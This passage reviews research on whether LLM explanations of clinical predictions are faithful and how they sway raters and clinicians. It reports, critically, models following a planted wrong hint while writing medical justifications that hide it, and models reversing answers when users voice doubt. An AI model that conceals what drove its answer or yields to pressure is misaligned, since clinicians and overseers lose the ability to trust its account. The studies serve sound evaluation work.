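| RCA with GPT-4.1 | 1 | 5 | 55 | 8.87 |
| Always "no clot" | 0 | 0 | 59 | – |

Shao and colleagues don't report separate EBM scores for right and wrong predictions, but if the mean of 8.71 covers all 63 test patients, the explanations of wrong predictions must have scored well. Even if the 13 explanations of correct predictions all scored 10, the other 50 would have averaged (63 × 8.71 − 13 × 10) / 50, or 8.37. But the doctors marked 100 explanations from Qwen3-235B, more than the thrombosis test set contains, so the real sample may have been different.

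Qwen3-235B also wrote the explanations for CatBoost's predictions. CatBoost was right about 47 patients instead of 13, but the explanations of its predictions scored 1.4 points lower. One possible reason is that Qwen3-235B could choose the factors that best supported its own predictions, but had to justify CatBoost's using CatBoost's importance scores. The gap was only 0.12 points on both diabetes and heart disease, so the thrombosis result may be unusual.

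Shao and colleagues argue in the main text that accurate predictions and good explanations both come from a deep understanding of the data. But in the appendix, they report "no direct correlation between predictive performance and explanation scores" and conclude that LLMs write well "regardless of whether their predictive results are correct or not".

The thrombosis results fit the appendix better. Across the 26 methods with both figures, the correlation between accuracy and mean EBM score is about −0.1. Accuracy is a crude measure here because it mostly reflects how rarely a method predicts a clot. When the researchers removed the granulocyte-to-lymphocyte ratio from the data, RCA with GPT-4.1 made 41 correct predictions instead of 55 but found three clots instead of one. Its mean EBM score rose from 8.87 to 9.13. Havaldar and colleagues also found little connection between expert alignment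 and accuracy.

One result for heart disease looks like a processing error. Baichuan-M2, an LLM specialised for medicine, was right about only 14 of 193 patients, so reversing every answer would have made it 93% accurate. The most likely cause is swapped labels. The mean EBM score of its explanations was 8.25, which did not indicate a problem.

The thrombosis predictions did not look much better when Shao and colleagues repeated the test on an expanded dataset of 1,891 patients. The highest MCC of any method was 0.105.

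### When a patient at high risk stays well

A false alarm doesn't prove that the explanation was wrong, and even 50 false alarms may not. Qwen3-235B predicted a clot for 54 patients, and four of them had one. If it predicted "clot" for anyone with a risk of about 10%, five or six clots would be expected, which is close to the actual number. Its account of each patient's risk factors could be sound, and the error could lie in turning a modest risk into a "yes".

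That defence fails if the explanation says that a clot is likely. If each of the 54 flagged patients had a 30% risk, about 16 would have had clots, and a total of only four would be extremely unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for the flagged group's risk is about 3% to 18%. This range includes the dataset average of 10%, so the test provides no evidence that the patients Qwen3-235B flagged were at above-average risk.

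If a model predicts probabilities, an assessor can use a better test, which is to check its calibration. A model is well calibrated if the outcome occurs in about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 60% of those with a predicted risk of 60%, and so on. An assessor groups patients with similar predictions and compares the average prediction in each group with the share who had the outcome.

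Wang, Jian and Wu (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for postoperative analgesia risk stratification and clinical decision support*, tested ten statistical models this way. The models predicted which of 197 patients would have poor pain control after abdominal surgery, which 58.4% of them did. The study summarised the errors with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't). A prediction of 0.8 gives a squared difference of 0.04 if the outcome occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

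| Model | Ranks a patient with poor pain control above one without | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 79.8% of the time | 0.259 |
| Logistic regression | 79.4% | 0.177 |
| AdaBoost | 77.9% | 0.195 |
| Same 58.4% for everyone | 50% | 0.243 |

The last row is not in the paper. Its Brier score is 0.584 × 0.416, or 0.243. Naive Bayes ranked patients best, but its Brier score was worse than that of predicting the average risk for everyone. Wang and colleagues then recalibrated the models, adjusting the probabilities to match the observed rates while largely keeping the patients in the same order. This lowered Naive Bayes's Brier score to 0.181. An explanation based on the original model could therefore have named the right risk factors but given a badly wrong percentage.

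Measuring calibration requires many patients. Wang and colleagues divided the predictions into ten bands, with an average of about 20 patients in each. If ten of 20 patients have the outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 30% to 70%. The calibration curves were less stable for predictions below 50%, where there were fewer patients.

Asking an LLM for its confidence doesn't produce a calibrated probability. *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (2024) explains that LLMs assign probabilities to sequences of words, not to clinical outcomes. Dasula and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B stated confidence between 0.86 and 0.94 whether its accuracy was 49% or 75.3%. Larger and newer models may do better, but an assessor should check their stated probabilities against outcomes, as with any other probabilities.

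### Explanations written without the model's reasons

A well-calibrated prediction can still come with an unfaithful explanation. The risk is obvious when an LLM must explain another model's prediction without seeing how that model reached it. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, tested this with an XGBoost model that predicted in-hospital death for intensive-care patients. They gave Llama 3.2 3B, a very small LLM, each patient's data and predicted risk but no SHAP values.

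The researchers compared the factors in the explanation with the three with the largest SHAP values. They divided the number of shared factors by the number of distinct factors across the two lists. If the LLM names three factors and one of them is in the top three, the score is 1/5, or 0.20.

| Measure, 14 patients | Single prompt | Four steps, including a guideline check |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the top SHAP factors | 0.17 | 0.08 |
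| Use of guidelines | 0.14 | 0.76 |
| Explanation matches the predicted risk level | 13 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

With the single prompt, half of the explanations included none of the model's top three factors. Adding a guideline check made the explanations look much more evidence-based but did not bring them closer to the model's reasons. Three of them did not match the risk level they were meant to explain.

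The sample is too small to show that guidelines reduce faithfulness, and the two overlap scores have overlapping confidence intervals. A larger LLM might also guess better. But without the attributions, any LLM would still have to guess the risk model's reasons, and its best guess would be the factors that usually matter in medicine. If the risk model had learned an odd rule, such as that asthma protects against death from pneumonia, the explanation would probably leave it out.

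### Removing reasons, moving answers and planting hints

When an LLM makes the prediction itself, there may be no separate calculation to compare with its explanation. Researchers can instead change the prompt and see whether the answer changes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, testing GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

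Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The model changed its answer in only 10% to 12% of these tests.

| Result | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the full questions | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| Removals that turned a right answer wrong | 5% | 11% | 9% |
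| Removals that turned a wrong answer right | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| Accuracy after removals | 90% | 78% | 84% |

Removing reasons harmed all three models overall, as the last row of the table confirms. GPT-5 answered 92 questions correctly and eight incorrectly. It lost 5% of the correct answers, or 4.6, and corrected 31% of the incorrect ones, or 2.5. Claude lost 9.5 correct answers and gained 2.0, and Gemini lost 8.0 and gained 2.4. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removing a reason helped more often than it harmed, which would suggest that the stated reasons were not the real ones, but the two rates they compare have different denominators.

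The gains also come from only 8 to 14 questions per model. An LLM's answers can vary between runs, so some wrong answers might have become right on a second attempt with nothing removed, and the paper reports no repeat run to check this.

The low rate of changed answers also doesn't prove that the reasons were false. One question describes a baby with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and white blood cells containing large pockets of microbes. If researchers delete the phrase "recurrent bacterial infections", the next sentence still mentions his hospital stays for infections, and the other signs still point to the same rare syndrome. A doctor who had relied on the infections would give the same answer. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one reason at a time can't capture how reasons work together. For a risk prediction, researchers could measure how far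 the probability moves, which would detect effects too small to change the answer.

In the second test, the prompt included three solved examples in which the correct answer was always B. This didn't lead the models to favour B, which they chose only 1% or 2% of the time when another answer was correct. None of the explanations mentioned the pattern, but leaving out something that had no effect is not unfaithful. Gemini, however, may have avoided B, since it was right 80% of the time when the answer was B and 97% when it wasn't. The study's measure of bias would not have detected this.

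**Planting hints.** The third test gives the clearest evidence. The researchers added a line to the prompt saying that a particular answer was correct. When the hint was wrong, the results were:

| Result | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the hinted answer | 74% | 80% | 85% |
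| Mentioned the hint in the explanation | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Here the researchers knew what had changed the answers, and most of the explanations didn't mention it. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint more often, but Claude followed it about 80% of the time whether or not they did. The hint was phrased as a fact, so models trained to follow instructions could be expected to accept it. The researchers also searched for acknowledgements by keyword and may have missed indirect ones. Neither point explains why GPT-5's and Gemini's explanations gave medical arguments for a wrong answer without mentioning the hint.

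An LLM that explains another model's risk prediction is in a similar position, because the prediction gives it a conclusion to defend. An assessor can test for this by giving the LLM the same patient's data twice, once with a predicted risk of 10% and once with 70%. If it writes an equally confident medical case for each, its explanation is not evidence that the prediction is right.

### What physicians and patients noticed

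Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' answers to 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. All ratings were from 1 to 5.

| Mean rating | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy, physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness, physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Trustworthiness, laypeople | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
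| Ease of understanding, laypeople | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, but the laypeople trusted all three models about equally. The laypeople also found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand, although the physicians rated them the least accurate. Claude's completeness score may be low partly because the researchers limited its answers to 300 tokens. The ICC for the average of the five physicians' scores was only 0.49, so their ratings of individual answers are much less reliable than the overall means.

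The physicians' ratings measure plausibility, although the paper describes them as measures of faithfulness. A physician can tell from the text whether an answer is logical, accurate and safe, but not which part of the prompt produced it. The same limit applies to checks for factual errors, such as those by Zhu and colleagues in *ClinicRealm*, because an explanation with no errors may still not give the model's real reasons.

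### When a user voices doubt

Doctors can question an LLM about its explanation, but the reply may depend on how they ask. In *A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation*, researchers asked LLMs to explain predictions of death in hospital and state whether they agreed with the predictions, then expressed doubt. Models trained mainly to follow instructions frequently reversed their answers. Those trained to reason at length were more stable, but still changed their answers too easily.

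A question that expresses doubt adds no information about the patient, so the LLM's reasons for expecting a death are as good after the question as before it. A reversal therefore suggests that the LLM's position didn't depend firmly on those reasons. The pilot study also found that the LLMs relied heavily on the risk model's output rather than on what happened to the patients. Whether an LLM agrees with a prediction or reverses its position is therefore only weak evidence about whether the prediction is right.

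*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that LLMs don't abandon the scientific consensus when users express scepticism. But some models held firm only by accident, and they didn't stay firm in later turns of the conversation or on other subjects. Scientific consensus may also be easier for LLMs to defend than a prediction about one patient, because it appears many times in their training data.

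A test of whether an LLM changes its predictions when they are questioned should include both right and wrong predictions. An LLM that never changed its predictions would look stable but would keep every false alarm. If it reversed right and wrong predictions equally often, its reversals would not help a doctor find the errors. A useful LLM would reverse wrong predictions more often than right ones, ideally because it had rechecked the record.

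### What an LLM can truthfully say about attributions

The design of the postoperative pain study by Wang and colleagues avoids some of these problems. The LLM received the patient's data, the predicted risk and the feature attributions, and put them into words, but it didn't make the prediction. The researchers told it not to add diagnoses, treatment advice, claims about causes or unsupported medical conclusions, and they checked its text against the numbers. They don't report how many texts failed the check.

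One patient was a 61-year-old woman taking the painkiller tilidine after bowel surgery. Her pain score rose from 2 to 5 between four and eight hours after the operation. The model put her risk of poor pain control at 77.3%, mainly because of this rise, according to the study. The sentences below are invented examples of what an LLM could write from this information.

| Sentence | Do the inputs support it? |
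|---|---|
| "The model estimates a 77% risk of poor pain control." | Yes |
| "The rise in her pain score increased the estimate most." | Yes, if the attributions are right |
| "About 77% of patients like her have poor pain control." | Only if the model is well calibrated |
| "Her pain is rising because the tilidine is wearing off." | No, this is a claim about her body, not the model |
| "Switching to oxycodone would lower her risk." | No, this needs evidence about treatment |

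The difference the study found between the drugs does not justify the last sentence. Among matched patients, 67.1% of those on tilidine had poor pain control, compared with 50.6% of those on oxycodone. But doctors chose the drugs, and other differences between the patients could explain part of the gap. Even a randomised trial could only show how the treatments affect pain control, not why the model gave this patient 77%.

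The second sentence depends on the attribution method, and there is reason to question it here. A 59-year-old man in the study had the opposite pattern, as his pain score fell from 5 to 2. His predicted risk was 74.9%, almost the same as the woman's, and both had an average score of 3.5. Yet the study attributes her risk to rising pain and his to a high average. The two patients also differed in other ways, including weight and diabetes, so this comparison is not conclusive. Rerunning the model on the woman's data with her two pain scores swapped would show how much the direction of the change affected her predicted risk.

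Wang and colleagues call their attributions "SHAP-inspired". For each variable, they replaced the patient's value with a randomly shuffled one and measured how much the prediction changed. Unlike true SHAP values, these attributions need not add up to the difference between the patient's risk and the average risk, so they would not support an LLM's statement that "the rise in pain accounts for 20 of the 77 percentage points". Shuffling the average pain score but not the two original scores also creates impossible patients, whose average doesn't match their scores.

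A faithful explanation can still be medically weak. For a 72-year-old man with a low body mass index, the study lists his age and low weight as signs of vulnerability that added to his risk. If the attributions are right, an LLM can truthfully say that these factors raised the model's estimate. But patients in the study with good and poor pain control had almost the same age and body mass index, so an assessor would have to mark the explanation as faithful to the model but poorly supported as medicine.

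The LLM also has to state exactly what the model predicts. "Poor pain control" meant either a pain score of at least 4 during activity after 24 hours or at least one extra dose of painkiller. Of the 115 patients who met this definition, 68 met it only because of the extra dose. The study didn't record when patients received these doses, so some may have had one before the eight-hour pain score, in which case the model would have been predicting something that had already happened.

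When Wang and colleagues defined the outcome by the pain score at 24 hours alone, AdaBoost ranked a patient with the outcome above one without it 57% of the time, down from 80%. The new order of important factors was essentially unrelated to the old one (rank correlation −0.09). An LLM that wrote "she is likely to be in severe pain tomorrow, mainly because her pain is rising" would have explained a prediction of one outcome with the reasons for another.

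## Telling sound medicine from fluent writing

A rater who gives an explanation a single mark may be rewarding the writing as much as the medicine. In *Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability*, Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues (2025) had an LLM judge mark citations, factual accuracy and overall quality separately. Their system, xHAIM, uses statistical models to make five predictions about intensive-care patients, including whether a patient has a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and whether the patient will die within 48 hours. An LLM then writes an explanation from summaries of the patient's record, the prediction and relevant medical knowledge.

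The judge works in two stages. First, the prompt tells it to act as an adversarial reviewer and list every possible fault in the explanation. It then uses that list as a checklist, decides which faults matter, and gives three marks from 1 to 5. The citation mark reflects whether references to the patient's documents are accurate and complete. The factuality mark reflects whether the text avoids unsupported medical claims, and the overall quality mark covers coherence, conciseness and clinical usefulness. The checklist makes the judge less likely to overlook an error because the text reads well, but only if the first stage finds the error.

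| Rater | Factuality: effusion / death | Overall quality: effusion / death |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, 1,000 explanations | 4.14 / 3.48 | 3.85 / 3.86 |
| Judge, 50 per outcome | 4.20 / 3.36 | 3.90 / 4.04 |
| First annotator, same 50 | 4.26 / 3.64 | 3.84 / 4.00 |
| Second annotator, same 50 | 3.96 / 3.70 | 3.80 / 3.80 |

Explanations of the risk of death scored lower for factuality but about the same for overall quality. Readers would not have seen this difference if the researchers had published only the overall score.

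The two sample explanations in the paper suggest a reason for it. The explanation about an effusion can cite radiology reports that mention the effusion by name, while the one about death has to rely on indirect signs, such as a slightly better chest X-ray. It adds that the model "likely weighed" this improvement heavily, but the LLM had no feature attributions to work from, so that claim was a guess.

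The judge's marks for overall quality also barely varied. If it gave only whole marks, the published means and standard deviations imply that it gave the same mark, 4, to 91 of the 100 explanations that the annotators also marked. Marks that vary so little can't separate sound explanations from unsound ones.

The two annotators had co-written the paper and run its experiments, and the paper doesn't describe either as a clinician. Petridis and colleagues report strong alignment between the judge and the annotators, but they compare averages and distributions of marks, not verdicts on individual explanations. All three raters gave lower factuality marks for death, but the gap ranged from 0.26 for the second annotator to 0.84 for the judge.

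### Four tests that separate content from style

The explanations compared in the xHAIM results differ in both content and wording. To find out which a rater responds to, researchers need to change one and hold the other constant.

| Test | What differs between the texts | Result that suggests a response to style |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | One medical fact | The accuracy mark stays the same |
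| Style-matched rewrite | The wording, plain or professional | The accuracy mark is higher for professional prose |
| Invented citation | A false claim has a reference to a study that doesn't exist, or has none | The mark is higher with the reference |
| Control for length | Length, among texts of equal accuracy | Longer texts score higher |

A researcher could plant an error in the sentence "His D-dimer is above the usual limit, which raises his risk of a clot" by changing "raises" to "lowers". A rater who gives both versions the same accuracy mark has missed the error, but may not know what a D-dimer is. Rewriting the correct sentence in different styles helps to distinguish this lack of knowledge from a response to style. The plain version might be "His D-dimer is high, so a clot is more likely", and the professional one "Elevated D-dimer confers increased thrombotic risk". Someone has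 to check that the two versions make the same claims, because even adding "markedly" to one would change its medical meaning.

Combining the two tests shows whether good prose hides errors. Suppose that raters give these mean marks out of 10 for accuracy to four versions of an explanation:

| Version | Plain prose | Professional prose |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| One planted error | 5.0 | 7.5 |

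In this invented case, the error lowers the score by three marks in plain prose but by only one in professional prose. A researcher who tested only accurate texts would find a difference of half a mark between the two styles and might dismiss it.

The thrombosis explanation for the 74-year-old man would suit a test of whether invented citations sway raters, because it attributes a threshold to "some studies". One version could keep that phrase, another could drop it, and a third could replace it with a nonexistent journal article. A rater who looks up the article should give the third version the lowest mark. If the rater gives it the highest mark, they are responding to the appearance of evidence.

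### Planted errors in health-record tasks

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in the work of AI agents that look up results and place orders in a test health-record system. The errors included doses ten times too high, skipped laboratory checks, and reported values that contradicted the record. Each faulty run had a correct twin, and six open-weight LLMs judged the two separately. The main measure is the difference between the two rates at which a judge raises a flag:

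Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct twins flagged

A judge that flags every run catches every error but has a Δ of 0. A perfect judge has a Δ of 1. Ghafouri also included 60 runs with harmless edits, such as fields in a different order, to check that judges weren't flagging runs merely because they had been edited.

The judges saw different amounts of information. These are the average results when the prompt told them to examine each step:

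| What the judge saw | Δ, error leaves the final answer unchanged | Δ, error changes the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the data from the record | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged about half of the faulty runs and about half of the correct ones. If the test had not included a correct version of each faulty run, they would have seemed to catch half the errors. They couldn't recognise errors even when an error changed the answer, because they had no record to compare it with.

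Seeing the agent's reasoning made the judges worse at detecting misreported clinical values, which were already the hardest errors to detect. Their Δ for these errors fell by 0.18. The judges may have relied on the agent's account instead of comparing it with the data, although the extra text could also have interfered with the check. Both possibilities are a concern when an LLM checks an explanation, because explanations can easily misreport values.

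Medical training didn't help the judges either. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. LLM judges and a rule-based checker that had the full record together caught 97% of the planted errors. But the checker's rules cover patient identity, doses, required tests and reported values, which are mostly what Ghafouri altered, so the checker might catch a smaller share of other kinds of errors.

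A planted-error test should also include deletions. Ghafouri cites a study in which LLM judges of clinical notes detected added or altered content but detected omissions little better than chance. For the thrombosis explanations, a researcher could remove the sentence about a normal platelet count and see whether the mark for balance falls.

### Wording, citations and length

Indirect evidence suggests that language affects verdicts on medical correctness. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts and an LLM judge used reference answers to decide whether answers to open questions were correct. Agreement between the experts and the judge had a kappa of 0.649. One of the two main sources of disagreement was language, such as poor Polish or incorrect terminology. They were supposed to assess only correctness, so the language probably influenced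 either the experts or the judge. Some of this influence may be legitimate, since a wrong term can change the medical meaning.

In the German hospital study, LLM judges favoured LLM-written summaries more than experts did, and style may be one reason. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) cites a study by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which clinical LLM judges tended to prefer AI-written answers to human ones, partly because of their length and style. It also cites work on general texts in which judges preferred wording they could predict more easily. If that holds in medicine, stock phrases such as "established risk factor" could raise an explanation's mark even when the factor is not established.

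To test for self-preference, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* compares different judges' rankings of the same answer, much as the German exam study compared judges' marks. The test doesn't show which judge is right, and the physicians' review of the answers was still incomplete.

Invented citations can mislead a judge through authority bias, the tendency to trust an answer more because it cites sources. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), which concerns telecommunications, warns that an answer with non-existent references might score higher than a correct answer without any. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites a comparison in which human and LLM judges were both susceptible to this bias but differed in how they overlooked misinformation. Having a clinician confirm an LLM judge's marks therefore does little to catch false references unless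 the clinician opens them. This is easy in xHAIM because the citations refer to numbered documents in the patient's record.

Length is the easiest feature of style to measure, but it is hard to separate from content. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) proposes a pass mark of below 0.2 for the correlation between a judge's scores and length on samples of controlled quality. The rank correlation of 0.93 in the intensive-care reports is far above this, but nobody controlled the quality of those reports.

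The pass mark is also reliable only with a large sample. With 50 texts, a judge whose true correlation is 0.30 would still pass about 23% of the time. A more direct test is to pad an explanation with sentences that add nothing and see whether the judge gives it a higher score.

The rubric seems to affect whether judges favour longer answers. DeLucia and colleagues cite one general study that found this bias and another that found none when each question had its own rubric. MedKIT's judges had the correct answer for each question, and they showed no length effect either.

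### Skin images: lay people and physicians

Tests on raters don't show how a convincing explanation affects someone who has to make a decision. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect in lay people and primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work under a new title on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

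In the first experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without AI. The AI was right about ten images and wrong about two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Three of the four groups also got an explanation, which was a heat map of the important areas, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a text by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images.

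| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The LLM text had the largest effect in both directions. Overall it still helped most, raising accuracy by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table stayed the same for a less accurate AI, the text would do more harm than good once the AI was right less than about 61% of the time:

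13.4 × 0.61 ≈ 21.1 × 0.39

Several models in the T-FIX sepsis test were close to that level. An average gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people can tell good explanations from bad ones.

Zewe adds in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people were more confident in their wrong answers when they had LLM text, and that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing. In the preprint, when the AI was right, the text's advantage over heat maps and similar images was clearest among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

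The misleading texts tended to apply real criteria to features that were unclear or only partly present, and rarely included invented clinical signs. In one case, the AI misclassified an unusual but benign mole as melanoma, and the text cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a recognised sign of melanoma, so a rater who checked the text against medical knowledge but didn't look at the image would have accepted it.

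The experiment doesn't isolate fluency, because the text also contained information that a heat map doesn't. Xu and colleagues add that their prompt may have produced an especially confident tone. Giving people the same statements in hesitant and confident wording would separate the effect of tone from the effect of content.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images. The AI helped them greatly when it was right but hardly changed their accuracy when it was wrong, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise makes physicians resilient, but the physicians' accuracy had little room to fall. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so a drop of 21 points was impossible. Accuracy would also stay the same if the AI persuaded a physician to replace one wrong diagnosis with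 another.

The comparison with 320 medical students has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues call a participant deferential if all of that person's correct answers were on images the AI got right. Students were deferential more often than physicians. But each participant saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each of those images would get them all wrong, and so count as deferential, about 69% to 78% of the time. If students knew less dermatology than physicians, more of them would count as deferential even if they were just as independent of the AI.

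There is better evidence that the text helped physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with LLM explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. Lay people showed the opposite effect. However, the text didn't improve physicians' accuracy more than the prediction alone did. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with LLM text and 25.8 points with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.

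Half the participants saw the AI's suggestion before making a diagnosis. Among physicians with LLM text, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher in this half than among those who diagnosed first. Columbia DBMI calls this a weak point in the protection that expertise gives. But dividing 153 physicians among eight groups leaves about 19 in each, so a 19-point difference is about four people.

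### Radiologists and three kinds of advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested specialists who could do the task well without AI. They gave 101 American radiologists the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The other three groups received advice from GPT-4. One saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and one saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

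Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The gains were 5.0 points with a plain diagnosis and 2.5 points with a list, neither statistically significant. Part of the advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, and 65% for the first item on its list.

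Spitzer and colleagues also measured how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's:

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | – |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

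Despite their expertise, the radiologists who received a list of five possible diagnoses from GPT-4 gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model in most of the cases where its first suggestion was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop looking for other options.

They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find errors. The table supports this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the plain diagnosis. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with the reasoning and 28% of the time with the plain diagnosis (combining its two rows). The reasoning neither made GPT-4's mistakes noticeably more persuasive nor helped radiologists much in catching them.

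When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis by faulty reasoning, radiologists agreed with it 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was sound. They may have noticed the faults and accepted the diagnosis because they could see it on the scan. But a hospital couldn't infer from their agreement that they had checked the explanation.

These comparisons all rely on few cases. GPT-4 was wrong about four cases when it gave step-by-step reasoning, five when it gave a plain diagnosis and seven when it gave a list, and the errors were not all on the same cases. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists were 94.0% accurate with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list, so the reasoning no longer had an advantage. But this analysis also excluded the cases where the format could have mattered most.

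Length alone doesn't explain the results, because the lists were longer on average (209 words) than the step-by-step texts (189 words). Adjusting for decision time and for the length of the advice and the answers reduced the reasoning group's advantage over the control group from 12.2 to 4.6 points. But the control group had no advice to read, so adjusting for the length of the advice also removes some of the effect of having advice. This is a general problem with statistical control and a reason to prefer texts matched for length.

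The radiologists rated the three kinds of advice as about equally helpful, but they followed wrong diagnoses far more often when given the list. Asking clinicians how useful they find an explanation is therefore a poor way to learn whether it misleads them.

### An endocrinologist and the risk of diabetes

Unlike those two experiments, a small test in *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) concerned a prediction of future risk. The paper's system, REVEAL, uses one LLM to write ten predictions of type 2 diabetes with explanations and a smaller LLM to score them. The final prediction is a majority vote among the highest-scoring ones. A senior endocrinologist read a patient's last two clinical notes, judged the risk, then read REVEAL's explanation and judged the risk again.

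The explanations never changed the endocrinologist's judgment. Chaturvedi and colleagues infer that they don't have undue persuasive influence. The paper presents four cases:

| Case | Recorded outcome | Endocrinologist | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | High |
| 3a | Low | Low | High |
| 3b | High | High | Low |

REVEAL's output matched the endocrinologist's judgment in the first two cases, so only the last two tested whether the endocrinologist would resist its explanations. The endocrinologist was right both times, but someone who gave in to half of all such explanations would still resist two in a row a quarter of the time.

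The endocrinologist's comments on those two cases are more informative than the count. In case 3a, REVEAL's output listed high triglycerides (a type of blood fat) as a risk factor but cited a glucose value as evidence, and the endocrinologist called the statement inaccurate. The endocrinologist also questioned a remark about a decongestant, but didn't comment on claims that a slightly raised muscle enzyme can be a marker of metabolic syndrome and that asthma and a cough are linked to insulin resistance. In case 3b, REVEAL's output described a man with a body mass index of 55.7 as low risk because his blood sugar was normal and his weight had not risen much. The endocrinologist replied that severe obesity and Hispanic ethnicity should count for more. This objection is about how much importance each factor was given, which checking individual facts would miss.

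### When expertise protects

Explanations can help specialists. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved and 20 got worse. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations also increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses. The added trust is useful only if dermatologists trust the system less when it is wrong.

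An LLM's explanations can persuade even experienced doctors. *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) reports that three experienced doctors agreed with given diagnoses significantly more often after reading an LLM's explanations, although between 5% and 30% of the LLM's outputs contained potential errors. Some of the extra agreement may have been correct, since the explanations could have reminded the doctors of a link they had missed.

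The experiments suggest that expertise protects clinicians best when they know the particular condition well, can see the scan or record, and have formed their own view first. The radiologists had the knowledge and the scans but hadn't always formed their own view first, and many followed wrong suggestions from a list. The endocrinologist had all three, but the test was tiny.

Asking clinicians to decide before they see the AI's advice may make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when they came before doctors had formed a first idea, but had little effect afterwards. Xu and colleagues found no difference in final accuracy between early and late advice. If late advice is easier to ignore, clinicians will ignore good advice as well as bad, so the better order depends partly on how often the AI is right.

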